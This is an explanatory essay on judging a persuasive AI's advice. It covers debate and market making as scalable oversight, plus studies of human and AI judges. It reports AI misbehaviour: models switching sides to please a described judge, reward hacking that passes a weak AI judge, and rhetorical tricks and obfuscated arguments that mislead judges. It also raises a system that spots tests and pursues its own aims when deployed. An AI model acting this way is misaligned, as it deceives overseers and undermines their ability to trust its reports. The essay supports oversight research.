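A trustworthy standard needs low wiggle room, but that isn't enough. A rule that gives high marks only to conclusions its author likes would never let contradictory conclusions through, but it would be worthless. Barstad suggests keeping the scoring rule too short to hold a long list of favoured conclusions, and hiding the overall conclusion from the parts of the program that mark each step. He would also have AI systems look for two permitted rules that each seem free of wiggle room but support opposite conclusions. If they find such a pair, the restrictions on the rules are too loose.

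The scheme depends heavily on accurate predictions of what reviewers would accept. Barstad acknowledges that these predictions most need checking on the arguments of a highly capable system, which people may not want to show reviewers in case the arguments manipulate them. Some arguments may also be impossible to divide into pieces that a person can judge. The method is therefore more promising for questions about computer code, where a reviewer can check small steps precisely, than for deciding whether a safety limit is still needed.

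### Whether the system would have changed sides

All these procedures estimate how well the system can persuade. The side it chooses to argue can itself be evidence, but studying that choice requires a separate experiment.

*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013) reports a well-known precedent with human experts. Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders. Some believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, each expert met a real lawyer and scored the same four case files, which they thought came from a large batch under review by a state agency.

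Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give the offenders higher risk scores than those who thought the defence had. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average prosecution-side expert would have scored an offender higher than about 80 percent of defence-side experts did. Not every expert was biased, and the effect was clearer on a test of psychopathic traits than on a more standardised checklist. That fits Barstad's idea, since a stricter scoring procedure leaves less room for the score to depend on who is paying.

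Since the files were identical, the offenders could not have caused the difference. But in real cases, experts may also choose whom they work for. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists whom they would work for in death penalty cases. Eighteen would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and none would do the reverse. Those eighteen were more opposed to the death penalty, on average, than the 140 who would work for either side or the court. An expert may therefore appear for one side because of her general views about punishment rather than the facts of the case.

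AI systems may be open to both influences. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) warns that a model told to act as a defence lawyer, for example, may include or leave out relevant facts to suit that role. Carro and colleagues described to models a judge whose outlook conflicted with the models' usual answer, then let the models choose a side. They often switched to the side the judge would like, but rarely departed from their usual answer without a description of the judge. Two of the four models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, switched more often when no opponent would reply, as was the case at the board's meeting.

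The board can test its own system by changing one thing at a time. It gives fresh copies of the system different trial records, some showing that lifting the limit is safe and others showing that it is dangerous, and asks each copy for a recommendation without suggesting a side. It then keeps the records the same and changes either the description of the board or the operator's instruction. The system's choice of side is evidence if it changes with the records, but not if it changes with the description or the instruction.

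Suppose the system recommends lifting the limit for all of 20 safe records and for none of 20 dangerous ones. By the earlier table, the board can put h, the system's chance of arguing for lifting when this is safe, at 87 percent or more, and l, its chance of doing so when this is dangerous, at 13 percent or less. If the board takes both limits at face value, the ratio h/l is at least 6.5, which is enough to raise the member's confidence from 20 percent to 62 percent even if the system's skill at arguing provides no evidence. To justify 95 percent confidence in this way, the board would need more than 200 dangerous records with no recommendation to lift the limit. Testing that many records would still take far less of people's time than hundreds of afternoons with engineers, because no human listener has to take part.

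The records have to differ in realistic ways, because 200 copies of the same file would mostly repeat one test. They also have to be convincing, since a system that recognised them as a test might follow the facts in it and its own aims at the real meeting.

### A rival with a reason to win

If a system doesn't try hard to argue the opposite case, the original conviction will look better founded than it is. The board can guard against this by giving the opposite case to a rival, such as another developer's system or a team of human experts, that earns a reward only if it convinces its listeners.

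If the rival succeeds, the board knows that a convincing opposite case exists and can use the higher of the two success rates. A failure is harder to interpret because the rival may be less skilled. The organisers should first have both persuaders argue the same sides of the same known questions. If the original system wins 90 percent of the time and the rival 50, the rival's failure on the board's question is only mildly reassuring. The rival also needs the same access to the trial records, or it may lose for lack of information.

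### Questions without an answer key

The board's question is partly factual and partly a value judgement. Engineers may eventually learn how many accidents follow from lifting the limit, but trial records can't settle how many accidents a faster system is worth. The board can treat the two parts separately and use questions with known answers to judge how far to trust the system about accidents. Nobody can measure a and b for the value judgement, just as nobody can for disputed moral principles.

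Training can't easily fill this gap. If developers reward a system for moral arguments that professional philosophers rate highly, it will learn to impress philosophers, but nobody has an answer key for checking whether it is also right more often.

Even without an answer key, the board can check whether the system could convince people of either side, because the limit on how often careful listeners can expect to end up confident still applies. If the system convinces 80 of 100 panellists that the delays matter more than the extra accidents, and 80 of another 100 that the accidents matter more, at least half of the convinced panellists must be wrong.

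A reassuring result is harder to interpret. When single advisers argued each side of 145 disputed questions in the 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues, the AI judge gave the same answer to a question in 78 percent of sessions on average. A judge that always agreed with its adviser would have given each answer half the time, so the advisers had not captured this one. But Carro and colleagues think the judge's prior opinions strongly influenced its decisions. A judge that never changed its mind would also look resistant to persuasion, even if its original opinion was wrong.

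## Whether hearing both sides makes conviction informative again

The board member has been trying to estimate how well an equally skilled persuader would have argued for keeping the limit. She could instead invite one to speak. Every member would then hear both cases, unlike in a split panel, where each listener hears only one, and each speaker could answer the other before the members decide.

### Debate as a game

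*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that people cannot judge unaided. Two systems answer the same question and then take turns making short statements, after which a person decides which system was more truthful and useful. One system's win is the other's loss, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Counting primes shows how this could be true. There are 172 primes below 1,024. Suppose a debater claims there are 173. The judge can add and can check whether a single number is prime, but doesn't have time to count them all.

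1. The debater has to say how many of its 173 primes are below 512 and how many are not. The true figures are 97 and 75, so at least one of its figures must be wrong.
2. The opponent points to a half with a wrong figure, and the debater has to split that half in the same way.
3. After ten splits only one number is left, and the debater's count for it is wrong. The judge checks the number, and the debater loses.

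The debater's eloquence makes no difference, and twenty splits would be enough for a count up to a million.

Irving and colleagues generalise this with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. A judge with limited time and one adviser can settle questions in the class NP, where a correct "yes" has a short, easily checked proof. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle every question in PSPACE, which includes counting problems like this one and finding the best move in many board games. They call this only an analogy, since real debaters are imperfect and people tend to favour arguments for what they already believe.

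They also tried the game on pictures of handwritten digits, with a program as the judge. The program named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time when it saw six random pixels. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing which six pixels to reveal, the honest one won 88.9 percent of the time. In that version, the judge only had to compare the two digits the debaters had named. In a harder version, where the liar won if the judge picked any wrong digit, the honest debater won 74.4 percent of the time.

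### Why two irresistible speakers can still leave evidence

Suppose the system convinces every board it talks to, whichever side it argues and whatever the facts are. A board that hears it alone learns nothing from being convinced. But if two copies argue opposite sides before the same board, they can't both convince it. Since they are equally skilled, something other than skill must decide the outcome. The verdict depends on the facts if the strength of the evidence decides it, but not if the speaking order or the members' earlier opinions do.

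Researchers often describe debaters with Elo ratings, which come from chess. A debater's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two ratings, R₁ for the debater and R₂ for the opponent:

Pr(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

Suppose defending the truth adds 100 points to a debater's rating. Between equally skilled debaters, the one with the true side then wins 64 percent of the time. This rate is the same whether both are beginners or both are more persuasive than any human, because it depends only on the difference between their ratings. The verdict has a likelihood ratio of 64/36, or about 1.8.

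The persuaders' skills cancel out only if they are equal. In the table, the system arguing for lifting the limit has a growing lead over its opponent, while the truth still adds 100 points.

| System's lead in skill | Chance it wins if lifting the limit is safe | Chance it wins if lifting is dangerous | Member's probability that lifting is safe if it wins | Her probability if it loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
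| None | 64% | 36% | 31% | 12% |
| 200 points | 85% | 64% | 25% | 9% |
| 400 points | 95% | 85% | 22% | 8% |

A member who starts at 20 percent learns almost nothing when a system beats a far weaker opponent. A human engineer who has to answer the system without help might be such an opponent.

### What a judge's accuracy measures

To find out whether the second speaker helps, researchers compare debate with the single-adviser setup. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) introduced this comparison. If a coin toss gives the adviser the right answer half the time, the judge is right when a truthful adviser convinces her and when a false one fails to. With a and b as before, her accuracy is

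½a + ½(1 − b)

This equals 50 percent exactly when a and b are equal, meaning that her conviction depends on the adviser's side and not on the facts. An accuracy of 60 percent means a truth advantage of 20 percentage points, but that doesn't determine the likelihood ratio.

A debate verdict is easier to convert into a likelihood ratio. Suppose the judge is right 70 percent of the time, whichever answer is true. She then picks a given answer 70 percent of the time when it is true and 30 percent of the time when it is false, a ratio of about 2.3. Her verdict would take the board member from 20 percent to 37 percent. To reach 95 percent, the board member would need a judge who is right almost 99 percent of the time.

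Some of a judge's accuracy comes from what she already knew, so these figures mean little without her accuracy before the debate.

### Debates about a hidden text

The most encouraging early result comes from Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. AI models that could read a science-fiction story debated a question about it, and judges who could not read the story had to choose between two answers.

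| Judges | Accuracy with no help | With a single adviser | With a debate | Likelihood ratio of the debate verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 7.3 |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% | 3.2 |

Human judges who were at least 75 percent sure after reading a debate were right 94 percent of the time, so strong convictions were better evidence than weak ones.

Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive, for example by having each one write up to 16 versions of an argument and letting another model pick the most convincing. This made AI judges less accurate when they heard a single adviser, because the advisers improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones, but more accurate when they heard two debaters. The advantage of arguing for the true side grew as the debaters improved, whereas the Elo example held it at 100 points.

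In these debates, the debaters could quote the story, and software marked each quotation that matched the text. The board may have no such check. Khan and colleagues warn that without one, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story. The opponent may have helped mainly by finding passages that a single adviser would have left out. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many errors in the single-adviser setup arise because the adviser obscures the relevant evidence. An opponent with access to the records could show the board the six failed trials that the system left out.

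### Judges who already have opinions

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested judges who already had opinions to defend, unlike people judging a story they know nothing about. Of the 68 judges, 34 held mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 were sceptics. They assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as whether homemade cloth masks filter the air less well than surgical ones. Each judge gave a first answer, spent three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o adviser assigned a random side, and then answered again. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

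| Judges | Accuracy before and after a single adviser | Accuracy before and after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 63% → 56% | 64% → 71% |
| Sceptical | 59% → 64% | 62% → 69% |
| All | 61% → 60% | 63% → 70% |

Debate's lead over the single adviser was clear among mainstream judges, but among sceptics it could have been chance (p = 0.2).

In the published figures, judges with a single adviser switched answers in about 37 percent of sessions, and only 48 percent of those switches were towards the truth. With a debate, they switched in 26 percent of sessions, and 63 percent of those switches were towards the truth. So a judge who switched after hearing a single adviser was about as likely to be wrong as right, while one who switched after a debate was probably right, though far from certain to be. The final accuracy of 70 percent owes much to what the judges knew at the start.

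Rahman and colleagues also used AI judges. Those assigned a persona with a particular background and beliefs were right 78.5 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 69.8 percent for those without one. These results may not carry over to questions that are new to the judge, since a model can learn a good deal about COVID-19 in training. Only AI judges assessed a further set of claims about climate change.

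In the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, people advised by a single Claude Opus 4.5 were right about half the time. The experiments also included debates between two copies of the model, which raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent (p = 0.028). Part of that rise may be a return to the average, because the group started below chance. With only about 90 judges, 57.6 percent is also compatible with guessing. Combining several people's verdicts, with more weight for confident ones, gave 65.3 percent.

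Debate did not reliably help AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

### Whether the debaters' opinions decide the verdict

A debater that sincerely holds a false belief isn't lying when it defends that belief, so it may defend it very well. Carro and colleagues designed their 2025 experiments around this point and found that models had an advantage when defending their own answers. This advantage fits the premise that lying is hard, but it also means that a debate may reveal what the debaters believe rather than what is true.

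Suppose two copies of a system debate questions like the board's. Both believe the right answer to 80 percent of them, and the side arguing for the answer they believe wins 75 percent of the debates. The right side then wins 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25, or 65 percent of the time, which gives the verdict a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. If the copies are right only half the time, the verdict is no better than chance.

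A board that awards points for clarity could even favour the less sincere side, whose arguments scored higher in the same experiments. The second speaker's advantage with the AI judge is easier to remove, because both debaters can write each statement without seeing the other's, and the organisers can show the statements in either order.

### Predicting where the argument will end

Evan Hubinger's 2020 proposal, *AI safety via market making*, replaces the two opponents with a search for anything that would change the listener's mind. One model predicts what the listener will believe after hearing all the arguments. A second model earns a reward for presenting the argument that moves that prediction most, in either direction. After several rounds, the listener gives a final answer, and the first model learns from the error in its predictions.

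The board's ten trials, four passes and six failures, show how this should work. The first model starts by predicting that the member will be 20 percent confident. The second model shows her the four passes, and the prediction jumps to 80 percent. The second model can now move the prediction furthest by revealing the six failures, which lowers it to about 0.5 percent. With enough practice, the first model should predict 0.5 percent from the start, because it has learned that the second will reveal the failures. Developers then discard the second model and keep the first. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) explores a related scheme in which language models trade on the probability that a claim is true.

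A settled prediction would show whether anything the board member hasn't heard would change her mind, which is close to her own question. But the prediction might settle on a falsehood if a bad argument still convinces her after she has heard every reply to it. It might also never settle, because the second model gets no reward once the prediction stops changing and so could get more by releasing evidence a little at a time, or at random.

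Long arguments are another difficulty. In the prime-counting debate, the judge needed to check only one number because an opponent picked out the disputed half at every step. In market making, the person has to reach the right total herself, and she has no reason to trust the second model's figures for each half.

### Shared blind spots

Two copies of one system are equally skilled, as the cancellation requires, but they also tend to make the same mistakes. If both wrongly assume that the test environment resembles normal operation, neither will challenge the assumption, and the board may take their agreement as confirmation.

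Adding judges of the same kind doesn't help much either. *SLMJury* (2026) tested AI judges on whether answers were correct, and the best panel of three scored 89.61 percent, against 89.55 for the best single judge. If each judge's errors have a correlation of ρ with every other judge's, then K judges reduce random error only as much as this number of independent ones:

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.8, ten judges are worth about 1.2.

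When Carro and colleagues had panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss a debate, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5 percent of the time and a wrong one 8.6 percent of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up a right answer 11.1 percent of the time and a wrong one 27.8 percent of the time, so the board would do better to choose its second speaker, and any AI judges, from other developers.

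### Rhetoric that survives an opponent

An opponent can correct a false statement more easily than it can undo a good impression. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by showing 369 people AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used the trick, whether or not that side accused the real culprit. The researchers had kept only debates in which the trick swayed at least one AI judge, so an average debater's tricks might work less well.

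Only 30 percent of the people who read a manipulated debate could say which side had used a trick. Human judges were right 63 percent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second, whereas the AI judge favored the side that spoke last. But there were only four stories, and in each the same side always spoke first, so some of this gap may come from differences between the stories.

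Training against a judge makes such weaknesses more serious. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker AI judge's verdicts as the reward. Without an opponent, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without the critic. But this worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critic's arguments. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer arguments and won almost every time, although many of the solutions must have been right. The board could also limit the length of both speakers' arguments, but this might cut short an explanation it needs.

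### Arguments that nobody can check

In the prime-counting game, the opponent always knows which half is wrong. Real arguments may have a thousand steps and one flaw that neither debater can find. Researchers call these obfuscated arguments. Because of them, an opponent's failure to refute an argument does not establish that it is true. If the opponent would find a flaw only half the time, its failure to find one gives the board member no more evidence than a check of her own that is equally unreliable.

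The honest side may also need far more computing power than it has. In the original theory, its work could grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed versions of debate in which the honest debater can win with a manageable amount of work, even against a liar with exponentially more computing power. These mathematical guarantees apply to idealised judges, and an afternoon's discussion of a safety limit doesn't meet their conditions.

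The judge must also be able to use what the opponent finds. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of AI models on programming and logic problems. The stronger model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and the weaker model judged. The critic helped in three pairs, but in the other two the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked less once it had the critic's opinion to summarise. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the same could happen to a board that treats the second speaker as one more authority. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique may provide most of the benefit.

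Checking a few facts can even make things worse if the members choose the wrong ones. They might confirm the system's claim about how many hours engineers spend on approvals, which is true but irrelevant to safety, and then trust everything else it said.

The speakers could help the members choose. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the advisers work together to reduce their dispute to a few simple points that the judge can verify. The method improved judges' accuracy by 12.9 percent on average, and its advantage over debate was greatest when the judge was much weaker than the advisers. For example, two systems might agree about the trial results and disagree only about whether the trials resembled normal operation. The board could then ask an engineer to test that point. If no engineer can test it, the members will have to take one system's word for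 it, even after hearing both.
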